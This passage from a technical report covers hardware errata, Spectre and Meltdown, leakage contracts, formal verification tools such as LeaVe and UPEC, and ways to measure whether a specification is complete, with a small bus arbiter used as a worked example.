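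For each erratum, the researchers recorded its triggers, the context where it occurs, such as inside a virtual machine, and its observable effects. They described these at three levels, from the maker's exact wording up to broad classes, with 60 categories at the middle level. Two people independently classified every erratum, using a program that highlighted likely phrases. They agreed on more than 80% at first and settled the rest over seven rounds of discussion.

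According to the researchers' summary of *RemembERR*, 49% of the errata need at least two different types of trigger. *ISAAC* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AMD erratum that combines three conditions. The processor may fail to raise a debugging exception when a program writes data across a certain memory boundary, a breakpoint covers the part after the boundary, and "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions" also holds.

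Combinations like this are hard to test because their number grows quickly. Thirty types of trigger make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each type includes many specific events. Engineers can test every trigger on its own and still miss about half of the errata in the database. Sun and colleagues note that even coverage (the share of a design's code and conditions that tests have exercised) close to 100% does not guarantee correctness, because a test can exercise two parts of a design separately without ever producing the interaction that fails. Proof would cover the combinations, but engineers can usually apply it only to selected blocks, and many of these triggers involve several parts of a chip at once. The most common triggers in RemembERR are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state and power throttling.

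Some flaws survived through 11 generations of processors, but this is weaker evidence of poor checking than it first appears. Test suites may plausibly have missed the flaws for over a decade, because makers reuse both designs and tests. But a maker may also know about a harmless flaw and decide that repairing it isn't worth the risk of introducing another. Intel marks 36 of the 37 errata in its July 2026 update "No Fix", meaning it has no plans to repair them. For several, it adds that it has seen no effect on commercial software or systems.

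### Repairing a chip after sale

The Pentium's division table was built into the silicon, so correcting it required a new mask for the chip's metal layers. That could not fix the faulty chips Intel had already shipped, which Gwennap estimated at four to five million. Software could avoid the error by checking each divisor and, if it could trigger the error, multiplying both numbers by the same factor before dividing, which leaves the quotient unchanged. This workaround reduced speed by less than 5%, but it helped only people who installed new versions of their programs.

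Makers of modern processors can repair some flaws by updating microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complex instructions, such as a cosine, as sequences of microinstructions. The original microcode is permanent, but the computer can load replacement pieces into the processor each time it starts. AMD repaired a serious flaw in its Zen 2 processors this way in August 2022. The processor could discard a program's changes to certain registers, so a calculation might continue with old values. Ormandy's *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers* describes a reliable way to reproduce the fault and confirms that this method no longer worked after the update.

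A microcode update can change only what microcode controls, so it may not be able to fix a faulty circuit that works without microcode. Sometimes the only remedy is to turn a feature off. In 2017 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, told owners of many Intel Skylake and Kaby Lake processors to disable hyper-threading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions. The Register's *Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake CPUs have nasty hyper-threading bug* (2017) reported their warning that the chips could otherwise "dangerously misbehave". Other kinds of firmware have similar limits. The encyclopedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* mentions a flaw reported in March 2020 that affected nearly all Intel chips of the previous five years and that no firmware update could fix.

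A fix also has to reach the machines that need it. In March 2024, Intel released a microcode update for a flaw related to Spectre (see the next section). The researchers Wikner and Razavi later found that the software repositories for Ubuntu, another Linux version, did not yet offer the update, according to Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method*.

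RemembERR found no suggested workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's. In Intel's July 2026 update, 31 of the 37 entries list the workaround as "None identified", although five of those also suggest some precaution. Many of the 31 are minor, like the counter that counts double, so the share without a workaround is a poor measure of how much harm the flaws do.

### Flaws that never reach a list

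Errata lists contain only the flaws that somebody found and the maker chose to publish. Intel began publishing its lists only after the division bug, and its first view of that bug shows how much a list depends on what the company counts as a flaw. The entries can also be vague. When users found that a program for testing prime numbers froze their Skylake computers, Intel stated that the processor "may hang or cause unpredictable system behavior" under complex workloads. *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, an essay on processor flaws, says this explains almost nothing and is typical of Intel's errata. Unless an entry gives the cause, a reader cannot tell whether the designers overlooked a case, worked from a faulty internal specification or relied on a wrong assumption.

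Errata lists leave out flaws that nobody has found. Sun and colleagues used language models to write tests for a processor design that had already been through several successful tapeouts, and found several unknown bugs. A short errata list may therefore mean that a chip is good or that few people have examined it closely. A processor that runs in millions of machines gets far more scrutiny than one made for a single customer, so its list tends to be longer even if its design is better.

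Errata cannot give a failure rate for chips designed by AI. The chips in RemembERR came from human-led projects. Kaivola and colleagues say a new Intel design typically takes a team of more than 500 engineers two to three years, with a separate organisation for validation. An AI system that writes RTL may make fewer careless mistakes than those engineers, or different ones, and may work from a much less detailed specification with far less testing. To estimate how often its designs fail, researchers would need to know how many it had produced, how thoroughly people had checked each one and how many of the flaws came from the specification. Errata lists do not include this information, even for chips designed by people.

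## Spectre and the behaviour that instruction set specifications leave out

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness that could make many fast processors leak secrets from memory while giving the right result for every instruction. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019) estimated in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* that billions of processors were exposed to Spectre and the related Meltdown. Unlike most errata, Spectre can affect a processor that meets its published specification, which did not mention the behaviour that leaks the secrets.

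### Speculation and the trace it leaves

A program often has to choose between two paths according to a value that hasn't yet arrived from main memory, and fetching that value can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a fast processor saves a copy of its registers, guesses the path from what the program did before, and starts to execute it. If the guess is right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time. If the guess is wrong, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path.

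*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) calls the abandoned instructions transient. These instructions leave the program's registers and memory as if the wrong guess had never happened, so people had assumed that wrong guesses did not matter for security.

But the processor does not undo changes to the cache. Data that a transient instruction fetched from memory stays in the cache, so later reads of that data are faster. If the address of the fetch depended on a secret, so do the contents of the cache, and an attacker can learn about the secret by timing reads. A typical victim is a program that checks whether a requested position lies inside a table before reading it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and read past the end of the table before the check fails.

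Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. In one demonstration, a JavaScript program read memory belonging to the browser running it. The attack can reveal data but cannot change it.

### A correct chip and an inadequate specification

Intel responded that the affected devices were "operating as designed", and rejected reports that a "bug" or "flaw" had caused the problem and that only its products were affected. Intel had a commercial interest in saying this, but independent experts also accepted that a correct chip could leak. Hill, a computer architect at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, calls the traditional agreement between hardware and software "Architecture 1.0". It covers functional behaviour but not timing. Hill concludes that this definition is inadequate, because a computer can satisfy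 it completely and still leak protected information through timing. CRA's *A Primer on the Meltdown Spectre Hardware Security Design Flaws* (2018) calls for experts to create an "Architecture 2.0". Kocher and colleagues likewise want instruction sets to state what information a processor may expose.

Even a proof that one of these chips always gives the results in the manual would not have exposed the leak, because the model used in such a proof omits timing, among other effects.

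### Whether Meltdown also met its specification

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that leaves the same kind of trace in the cache but obtains the secret differently. It exploits out-of-order execution, in which a processor runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if earlier ones have not finished. When an ordinary program tries to read memory reserved for the kernel, the core of the operating system, the processor must deny the read and raise an exception. On vulnerable chips, later instructions could use the forbidden value before the exception took effect. The processor then discarded their results, but a trace remained in the cache, which let a program with no special permissions read the kernel's memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second.

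Spectre makes a victim transiently read data that the victim is allowed to read, whereas Meltdown bypasses the hardware's own protection. KAISER, an operating system change that removes most of the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs, largely stops Meltdown but does not protect against Spectre.

Lipp and colleagues write that "on the architectural level" Meltdown poses no security problem. The forbidden read never completes, the processor raises an exception, and no register that the program can inspect ever holds the secret. On this reading, the chips met their specification. Kocher and colleagues write that Spectre also works on AMD's chips but that the weakness behind Meltdown was specific to Intel, though Lipp and colleagues left open whether other makers' chips had it. Intel and AMD implement largely the same instruction set, so its specification seems to have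 allowed both a design that was vulnerable to Meltdown and one that was not.

Meltdown can also reasonably be called an ordinary hardware bug. When an instruction set lets the kernel mark memory as off limits, this could mean only that forbidden reads will not complete, or it could mean that programs will not learn what the memory contains. Processors vulnerable to Meltdown blocked forbidden reads from completing but still let programs learn the contents, so they violated the specification under the second reading.

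Spectre leaves less room for argument, because the hardware has no rule about the end of the table that it could break. The bounds check that Spectre bypasses exists only in the victim's software, and the processor treats it like any other branch.

### Why confidentiality takes two runs to check

A single run is enough to show that a design violates an ordinary property, but confidentiality is a comparison between runs. If two runs start with the same public data and differ only in their secrets, an observer must see the same thing in both. Let Obs(x, s) be everything the observer sees, cycle by cycle, when the machine starts with public data x and secret data s. The requirement is that, for every x, s and s′,

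Obs(x, s) = Obs(x, s′).

A multiplier might finish in one cycle if either operand is zero, since the product is then zero, and in eight cycles otherwise. An observer knows one operand and can see when the circuit finishes, but cannot see the product.

| Public operand | Secret operand | Product | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 42 | 8 |

Both products are right, so the circuit meets the specification "the output is the product of the inputs". But the two runs take different times, which tells the observer whether the secret is zero. (If the public operand is zero, every run takes one cycle and the observer learns nothing.)

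No ordinary property of the inputs, outputs and timing expresses exactly this requirement. A multiplier that always takes one cycle is safe, and so is one that always takes eight, so the property would have to accept every run of both. But the short-cut multiplier's runs with a zero operand are also runs of the one-cycle design, and its other runs are also runs of the eight-cycle design, so the property would have to accept the leaky multiplier too.

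An engineer could instead require every multiplication to take exactly eight cycles. This is an ordinary property that removes the leak, but it also rejects the safe one-cycle design. An equivalent rule for a whole processor would be far too strict, because it would rule out caches, which are useful because they make some reads faster than others.

The usual solution is to put two copies of the design side by side, give them the same public data but different secrets, and require their observable signals to agree in every cycle. Existing tools can check this because it is an ordinary property of the combined circuit. The search is much larger, though, since doubling the registers squares the number of possible states.

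For a whole processor, the requirement also has to account for what the software does. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false. This program leaks the secret on any reasonable processor, whatever the hardware designer does. A useful specification therefore has to state which leaks the hardware must prevent and which ones programmers must avoid.

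### Leakage contracts

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a way to divide this responsibility. A leakage contract is a formal statement of what a processor may reveal through side channels. For a program P that starts in state σ, the contract gives a list of observations C(P, σ). Let H(P, σ) be what an attacker sees on the actual hardware. The hardware satisfies the contract if, for every program P and all states σ and σ′,

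if C(P, σ) = C(P, σ′), then H(P, σ) = H(P, σ′).

An attacker can distinguish two runs only if their contract observations differ. Programmers must therefore write programs whose contract observations do not depend on secrets. Changing a secret then leaves the contract observations (C) the same, so what the attacker observes on the hardware (H) also stays the same. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes this as a conditional guarantee, under which the hardware must protect the secrets of any program that meets the contract's constraint on software.

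The short-cut multiplier violates a contract under which multiplication reveals nothing, but satisfies one under which each multiplication reveals whether either operand is zero. It also satisfies a contract under which multiplication reveals both operands in full, but that contract is less useful because programmers relying on it must not multiply secrets at all. A contract that allows more leakage is easier for hardware to satisfy but gives software less protection.

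Guarnieri and colleagues built their main contracts by choosing what each contract exposes and for which instructions. A contract exposes the program's path and the memory addresses it uses, and may also expose the values it loads. It covers the instructions that the program really executes, and may also cover those on wrongly guessed paths.

Cryptographers had long relied on an unwritten contract of the simplest kind, assuming that a program was safe if secrets never affected its path, its memory addresses or the operands of instructions with variable timing. Guarnieri and colleagues show that a simple processor without speculation satisfies the version of this contract that exposes the path and addresses of the instructions a program actually executes. Spectre shows that modern speculative processors do not. Two starting states can differ only in a value beyond the end of the table, so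 the program takes the same path and uses the same addresses in both, but speculation leaves the cache in different states.

Speculative processors do satisfy the contract that also allows addresses on wrongly guessed paths to leak. Under that contract, the same chip is correct and the programmer has to prevent the leak, for example by inserting barriers that stop speculation. The choice of contract therefore determines whether Spectre is a hardware bug or documented behaviour, and who has to fix it, but it does not make existing software safe.

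Some proposed hardware defences delay memory reads until the processor knows it will need them, and others delay only operations that depend on speculatively loaded data. Guarnieri and colleagues used the framework to prove that both kinds protect data that a program loads only transiently. This is enough to confine an untrusted program, such as code from a web page, to its own memory, as long as the program contains the right bounds checks. But cryptographic code that has already loaded a secret legitimately may still leak it on a wrongly guessed path. The proofs cover simplified mathematical models of processors, not the RTL of any particular chip.

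### Proofs about RTL: the LeaVe verifier

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presents the first proofs that processors described in RTL satisfy leakage contracts. The paper's tool, LeaVe, joins two copies of a processor and assumes that both produce the same contract observations. It tries to prove that an attacker who sees when each instruction retires (finishes and commits its result) sees the same thing in both.

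LeaVe starts with many guesses of the form "this register always holds the same value in both copies". It uses a solver to search for a counterexample, discards the guesses that the counterexample refutes, and repeats until the remaining guesses hold at the start and continue to hold from each cycle to the next. If the remaining guesses include the statement that both copies retire instructions at the same times, the proof is complete. The proof is by induction, so it covers runs of any length.

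Leaks and wrong results are hard to separate, because a processor that miscalculates may also take the wrong path and leak information the contract does not allow. Wang and colleagues proved that the two can be checked separately. If a processor correctly implements its instruction set, engineers can check the leakage contract on the RTL alone, without a reference model. For one small processor, this cut the proof time from 33.5 hours to under two.

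They applied LeaVe to three open-source processors that use RISC-V, a free instruction set. Ibex is production-quality, and Sodor is meant for teaching. The table gives the strongest contract LeaVe could prove for each version.

| Processor | What timing may reveal | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two-stage and three-stage | The instructions executed and their addresses | 7 and 11 minutes |
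| Sodor, two-stage | The same, plus branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default version | The same as Sodor, plus whether a divisor is zero and whether memory accesses are aligned | 24.7 hours |
| Ibex with a small cache | The same as Sodor, plus whether a divisor is zero and the memory addresses used | 23.3 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | The same as default Ibex, plus the operands of multiplications | 21.5 hours |

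Failed attempts to prove stronger contracts revealed the leaks. On Ibex, a division takes one cycle if the divisor is zero and 37 otherwise. Sodor's leak is subtler because it comes from branch prediction. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not jump, and it takes longer when the prediction is wrong. If a branch's target is the next instruction, the program executes the same instructions whether or not it jumps, but the timing still reveals whether it jumped.

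Wang and colleagues' proofs for the RISC-V processors assume that no exceptions or interrupts occur and that programs use only unprivileged instructions. Meltdown begins with a read that raises an exception, so a proof under these assumptions would not have ruled it out. LeaVe handles only processors that retire at most one instruction per cycle, and it does not support contracts that cover wrongly guessed paths.

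### Unique program execution checking

In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018), Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues had already used two copies of a processor to look for leaks like Meltdown. In their method, UPEC, the copies differ only in a secret stored in memory that ordinary programs may not read. The checker tries to prove that no ordinary program can make the software-visible registers differ between the copies in any clock cycle. A delay that depends on the secret would make them differ, so the check covers timing as well as values.

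The solver searches all possible programs for one that exposes the secret, so nobody has to anticipate how an attack might work. It also starts from an arbitrary state instead of the reset state. As *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains, this accounts for every possible history of inputs, so a check of a few cycles can find leaks that would take a very long run to reach from reset. However, some arbitrary states can never occur, and these cause false alarms. Fadiheh and colleagues excluded many of these states by assuming that the cache works correctly and that the operating system's own code never reads the secret except during a wrong guess.

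They tested the method on RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V design whose simple processor executes instructions in order. When the secret was only in main memory, the proof succeeded in 35 minutes. When the cache already held a copy, the solver found 20 ways for the secret to reach internal registers that software cannot see. The team then spent ten person-days on induction proofs to show that the secret could go no further. They concluded that the original design had no such timing leak.

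Fadiheh and colleagues then made two versions that did leak. In one, they changed 17 lines out of about 250,000 to bypass a buffer in the cache. This sped up the processor by removing a delay between certain memory reads, but it also made the length of another delay depend on a secret. Both modified designs passed all the functional tests supplied with RISC-V, so an engineer judged only on speed and test results would have kept the 17-line change. UPEC found the first signs of each leak in about a minute, and a full demonstration took 3 minutes for one version and 18 for the other.

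UPEC also found a violation of the specification in the original RocketChip. Under the specification, software can lock a protected region of memory so that its boundaries can't change until the machine restarts, but RocketChip locked only the end address, so privileged software could still move the start. The developers have since fixed this. Ordinary functional verification could also have found this bug, but it would have accepted the 17-line change.

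The original UPEC property protects memory that the attacker's program may not read. Unlike a leakage contract, it does not specify which instructions a cryptographer can safely use on a key. Wang and colleagues point out that the property is fixed and does not correspond directly to an instruction-set-level specification. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* later extended UPEC from processors to entire microcontrollers, and *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) adapted it to circuits that may compute on secrets as long as the secrets do not affect the circuits' timing. *VeriCHERI* (2024) applied it to processors with CHERI, an extension that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer.

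### How far verification had come by 2026

Reineke's October 2026 account of the field still lists mostly small processors. Researchers have verified a simple out-of-order design in addition to LeaVe's three processors. They have also applied a tool called VeloCT to BOOM, a much more complex open-source core that executes out of order and speculates. VeloCT proves which instructions can safely take secrets as inputs. But it rules out all branches and memory accesses, even on public data, so the result is of limited use to programmers.

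Reineke concludes that current techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors. Their designs are also secret, so outside researchers could not verify them even with better tools. Researchers test the finished chips instead. One tool, Revizor, runs programs on pairs of inputs that should look the same to an attacker under a contract, and checks whether they do. It can find Spectre automatically, and researchers used a 2023 improvement to find several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

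Chip makers have started to make limited promises about timing. ARM and Intel now identify instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process, provided software switches on a special mode. RISC-V has a similar scheme that does not need the mode. These promises improve on a specification that omits timing, and they would prohibit the multiplier's short cut for the listed instructions. But Reineke notes that they do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation. It is an open question how to state the promises precisely as leakage contracts.

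Two 2026 reviews of AI in hardware security describe no test of an AI-generated processor for timing leaks. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that help engineers identify threats and write tests and assertions. Its case study concerns access control in an open-source NVIDIA accelerator designed by people. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) covers language models that predict leakage through power consumption and others prompted to produce cryptographic circuits with constant timing, but the prompt does not establish that the resulting circuit has constant timing. Somebody may have run a timing test that neither review mentions. LeaVe could check an AI-generated core of about the size of Ibex, because it takes Verilog as input regardless of who or what wrote it.

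### Observations that a contract does not name

A leakage contract is a specification, so it can leave something out too. Each proof covers only the attacker that the verifiers defined, and in LeaVe's proofs that attacker sees when instructions retire. DarkRISCV's contract does not expose the addresses a program reads data from, and the proof is valid because those addresses do not affect when instructions retire. An attacker who could watch the wires between the processor and its memory would see the addresses.

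Adding more observations to the attacker's view closes such gaps, but it makes the proof harder and can force the contract to expose more, leaving programmers fewer safe operations. The people verifying a design also have to think of each observation first. Kocher and colleagues warned in 2018 that almost any observable effect of speculation could leak information, including activity on the memory bus and in the arithmetic circuits. Other researchers have developed separate contracts for power consumption and verified Ibex against them.

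Suppose an engineer repairs the short-cut multiplier by making it wait until the eighth cycle to report any result. It now satisfies a contract under which multiplication reveals nothing through timing. But if it still finishes the zero case in the first cycle and sits idle for the other seven, it uses less power while idle, and somebody measuring the chip's power supply may be able to tell that an operand was zero.

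## How to measure whether a specification is complete

A proof can succeed even when its specification leaves something out, so engineers need ways to test the specification as well as the design. Vacuity detection shows whether each property actually constrains the design. Coverage and mutation analysis estimate how many faults the properties would catch. Completeness checking shows whether the properties allow only one output for each input. A specification can score perfectly on one of these tests and fail another. The arbiter is small enough to try all of them by hand.

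### Vacuity detection

A property passes vacuously when the situation it describes never arises. A tool can detect this by replacing part of the property with something stricter and running the proof again. Suppose the property is "if both devices request the bus, the first gets it", and an assumption rules out simultaneous requests. The tool replaces the second half with "false", which leaves "if both devices request the bus, then false". That can hold only if the devices never request the bus at the same time, so if the checker proves it, the original proof was vacuous. Without the assumption, the checker refutes the stricter version by finding a case where both devices request the bus, which gives the engineer an example of the situation the property was written for.

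The method also works for properties with no "if" in them. P1 requires at least one of g1 and g2 to be false. Deleting either option leaves a stricter property, "g1 is always false" or "g2 is always false". The original arbiter violates both, so both parts of P1 matter. The arbiter that never grants anything satisfies both, so a tool that checked them would flag the useless circuit that P1 accepts. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes the general method as mutating the specification's formulas. If the design still satisfies a changed formula, the part that changed played no role in the proof.

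Ilan Beer and colleagues published an efficient algorithm for this in 1997, for a restricted class of properties, and other researchers later extended the idea to more expressive ones. *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, mentions related checks in a tool called FormalCheck, which searched for triggering conditions that never occur and tracked variables that the proof never used.

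Vacuous passes often, but not always, point to a mistake in the design, the assumptions or the property. For example, if a company reuses the arbiter in a product with only one device attached, a property about simultaneous requests will pass vacuously even though nothing is wrong. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check. A user may therefore wait a long time for results of no interest.

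Vacuity detection also checks only the properties that someone wrote. P1 passes non-vacuously on the original arbiter, but 80 other designs without registers satisfy it too.

### Coverage

A formal verification team needs to know how tightly the properties constrain the design's behaviour. The usual coverage measure in simulation, the share of a design that tests have exercised, doesn't help with model checking, which examines every reachable state and would always score 100%. It can mislead even in simulation. *Complete Functional Verification* (Bormann, 2009), a dissertation about a commercial verification method, points out that a simulation with no checks on its results could reach the best possible coverage and would then report no errors.

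Hoskote, Kam and colleagues at Intel proposed such a measure in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999). Their method takes a design that satisfies all its properties, flips the value of one signal in one state, and checks whether the properties still hold. If they do, the proof did not depend on that value, and a fault there would go unnoticed. In real projects, the method exposed several gaps, one of which led to a bug that the first round of model checking had missed.

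The arbiter has no registers, so each row of its table can stand for a state. The table has four rows with two grant outputs each, so there are eight possible flips. P1 detects the three that turn on a second grant when one is already on. It misses the three that remove the only grant and the two that turn on a grant when there is no request.

The score depends on whether one counts states or individual flips. Hoskote and colleagues treat a state as covered if the properties detect a flip of at least one signal in it. By that count, P1 covers three of the four rows, or 75%, even though it accepts a circuit that never grants anything. Its score by individual flips is 37.5%.

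Researchers have also disagreed about what to change. Chockler and colleagues separate flipping a signal in a single state from fixing it to true or false throughout the circuit. They exclude input signals because the design doesn't control them. *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, another paper by Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, distinguishes between flipping a signal every time the design visits a state and flipping it on only one visit. The property "the second device gets the bus at some point" still holds if one grant among many is lost but fails if all of them are, so the same state can count as covered under the first definition and uncovered under the second.

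Measuring coverage can also be slow. The obvious method runs the model checker once for every altered design, and the number of altered designs grows with the number of states. Hoskote and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm about as fast as ordinary model checking, but it accepted only a restricted form of property. Chockler and colleagues objected that it could also assign different coverage to two properties with the same meaning. Their own algorithms handle more kinds of property and share work between the altered designs, which differ only slightly.

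### Mutation score

Mutation analysis usually edits the RTL, where engineers make their mistakes. A tool produces copies of the design, called mutants, each with one small change, such as an "and" replaced by an "or". The mutation score is the share of mutants that the properties detect.

Each of the four mutants in the table changes one of the arbiter's two equations. The table shows whether each one satisfies P1 and a new property, P2, which is "if any device requests the bus, some device gets it".

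| Mutant | P1: never two grants | P2: a request leads to a grant |
|---|---|---|
| g1 = false | holds | fails when the first device makes a request |
| g2 = r2 | fails when both make requests | holds |
| g2 = false | holds | fails when only the second makes a request |
| g1 = r1 or r2 | fails when only the second makes a request | holds |

P1 detects the second and fourth mutants, a score of 50%. With P2 added, the score is 100%.

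That figure depends heavily on the choice of mutants. A fifth mutant, g2 = not r1, grants the bus to the second device even when no device has requested it. This mutant satisfies both properties, so adding it lowers the score to 80%. Bormann calls the method heuristic because properties that detect every inserted fault may still miss others.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, cannot be detected because they behave exactly like the original. For example, changing the second equation to "g2 = r2 and not g1" alters the code but not the circuit's behaviour, because g1 always equals r1. A tool that counts equivalent mutants will report too low a score. Surviving mutants can also indicate that part of a design is redundant, as the second Chockler paper notes about low coverage in general. If changing some logic doesn't affect any requirement, the designers may be able to remove that logic.

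A mutant can also survive because of a bad assumption. If an engineer adds the assumption that the two devices never make requests at the same time, the mutant "g2 = r2" satisfies both P1 and P2, and the score on the original four mutants falls from 100% to 75%. Investigating the survivor would lead the engineer to the assumption, but an engineer in a hurry might dismiss the mutant as equivalent because it behaves exactly like the original under that assumption.

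### Properties that fix every output

A different approach looks for gaps in the properties without using the design, so a team can apply it before anyone has written the RTL. *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) presents an analysis that looks for "forgotten cases", where a list of properties does not constrain a certain output at a certain time. An engineer then examines each case and may add a property.

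Bormann developed a similar criterion independently. Let P(I, O) mean that all the properties hold when the inputs over time are I and the outputs over time are O. In its simplest form, the criterion is that, for all I, O and O′,

if P(I, O) and P(I, O′), then O = O′.

In other words, two circuits that satisfy the properties and receive the same inputs must produce the same outputs. Like the confidentiality checks in the previous section, this check compares two copies, but here the copies can be any two circuits that the specification allows. Contradictory properties would meet the criterion trivially, because no circuit satisfies them. A separate proof that the actual design satisfies the properties rules out such contradictions.

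For the arbiter, the criterion requires the properties to allow exactly one pair of grants in each row of the table. P1 and P2 fail it because they allow three pairs when neither device requests the bus and two in each of the other rows. As a result, 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 designs satisfy the specification, even though its mutation score is 100%. Six of these designs always give the bus to the wrong device when only one has requested it.

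Two more properties close the gap. P3 is "a device gets a grant only if it requested one", and P4 is "if both devices make requests, the first gets the bus".

| Properties | Mutants detected | Flips detected | Designs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 81 |
| P1 and P2 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 24 |
| P1 to P3 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| P1 to P4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Properties P1 to P3 detect every mutant in the original list and every single flip, but they still allow a second design, which gives priority to the second device. Turning the first design into the second takes two simultaneous flips, g1 off and g2 on, and a method that makes one change at a time never tests that combination.

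Circuits with registers are harder, because an output may depend on something that happened long before. In Bormann's method, each property describes one complete operation, such as reading a word from memory. The checker proves that for any inputs, some property applies next, that the inputs and earlier operations determine which one, and that each property determines the outputs throughout its operation. Together, these checks cover runs of any length that start from reset.

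One of Bormann's examples is a circuit that connects a processor to a memory chip. The memory is organised in rows, and the circuit must open a row before reading from it. To save time, it stores the address of the last row it opened and skips the opening step when the next request is for the same row. Suppose the property for a read describes all the signals correctly but omits that the stored address must be updated. The specification then doesn't determine whether the next read should skip the opening step. Formal verification could miss a design fault that corrupts the stored address, and simulation probably would too, because the fault usually only makes the circuit open a row unnecessarily, and the data is still right. The circuit accesses the wrong row only if the next request happens to match the corrupted address. The completeness checker can find the omission without such a match.

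Requiring a specification to determine every output at every moment would be too strict, because some values do not matter. The data wires to the memory, for instance, need a definite value only during a write. Claessen's and Bormann's methods both let engineers declare such exceptions, so that the analysis can distinguish values left open deliberately from oversights. But the declarations can be wrong. One specification error that Intel's Core i7 team found was marking a signal "don't care" when it did matter. A completeness check would have required somebody to declare that exception but would then have accepted it.

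Even with exceptions, a complete specification comes close to describing the circuit a second time. Chockler and colleagues made this objection to an earlier method that required the design to match its specification almost state for state. They wanted specifications to be much more abstract than designs. An abstract requirement such as P1 applies to every arbiter, whereas P1 to P4 together exclude all but one. Writing a complete specification also takes time. Bormann reports that experienced engineers completely verified 2,000 to 4,000 lines of RTL per month on average. At that rate, one engineer would need about two to four years for a module of 100,000 lines.

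Bormann also reports that almost all the circuits verified this way in commercial projects since 1999 worked properly once built. However, Bormann worked for OneSpin Solutions, which sold the method, and gives no comparison with similar circuits verified in other ways. When faults escaped, engineers had written assumptions that excluded too many inputs, or had described the expected outputs inaccurately, which let a wrong circuit pass. Bormann concludes that an error can escape a properly conducted check only if the assumptions are too restrictive or the specification repeats a misreading that the designers had already built into the circuit.

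### Faults that the design already has

The original arbiter satisfies P1 to P4 and gets full marks in every column of the table. But if the first device never stops requesting the bus, the second device still waits forever. No mutant could have exposed this fault, because it is in the original design. Mutation analysis treats that design as correct and measures how well the properties distinguish other designs from it, without checking whether the properties capture what people wanted.

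Suppose an engineer repairs the arbiter so that the devices take turns when both keep requesting the bus. The repaired arbiter violates P4. If a mutation tool generated this design, the tool would count it as a fault that the specification had detected, and the score would improve because the specification rejected the better design.

If the engineer added a property such as "a device that keeps requesting the bus gets it within ten cycles", the checker would return a counterexample before any mutation analysis began, because the original arbiter violates it. The engineer would find the fault by writing down the requirement, without using the mutation score.

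A real fault of this sort occurred in the Core i7 project, where the RTL and the formal specification had the same outdated flag behaviour. Properties that described the old behaviour precisely would have failed after almost any change to that logic, including the correction. Chockler and colleagues give a reason to expect a design and its specification to agree in this way, which is that the designer often writes the specification and has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from it.

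Completeness checking has the same weakness in principle, but it can sometimes help an engineer notice the problem. With P1 to P3, it reports that the specification does not determine which device gets the bus when both request it. The engineer then has to decide, and may consider how long the other device will wait. The check also passes if the engineer writes P4 without considering this.

### Using the scores to write specifications

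Two recent studies from the University of Edinburgh use these measures to produce specifications as well as judge them. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, had a language model write properties and assumptions for existing designs from an English specification and the RTL. A tool then made 20 mutants of the design and checked the properties against each one. If the properties detected fewer than 85% of the valid mutants, the tool gave the undetected ones to the model, which revised its work for another round.

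Six of the seven designs ended with scores between 90% and 100%. Four of them passed the threshold in the first round, before any revision. Of these, a small processor and a circuit for the SHA-3 hash function scored 100%, and two serial-port designs scored 90%. The other two, a display controller and a signal-processing circuit, reached their best scores of 90% and 93.8% in the second round, so the evidence that revision helps comes mainly from them.

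The seventh design, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% after four rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say many of its surviving mutants had altered timing settings but caused no visible failure within the limited number of cycles the proof covered. They class these mutants as "true equivalents", together with edits to code that the tools ignore, and argue that a low score does not necessarily mean the properties are weak. They are right that rewriting the properties would not help if no failure can appear within those cycles. But a mutant that fails only after the last cycle checked is not equivalent to the original, and the chip would run for far more cycles than the proof covers. The low score is a fair warning to anyone considering relying on the verification that it would miss many timing mistakes.

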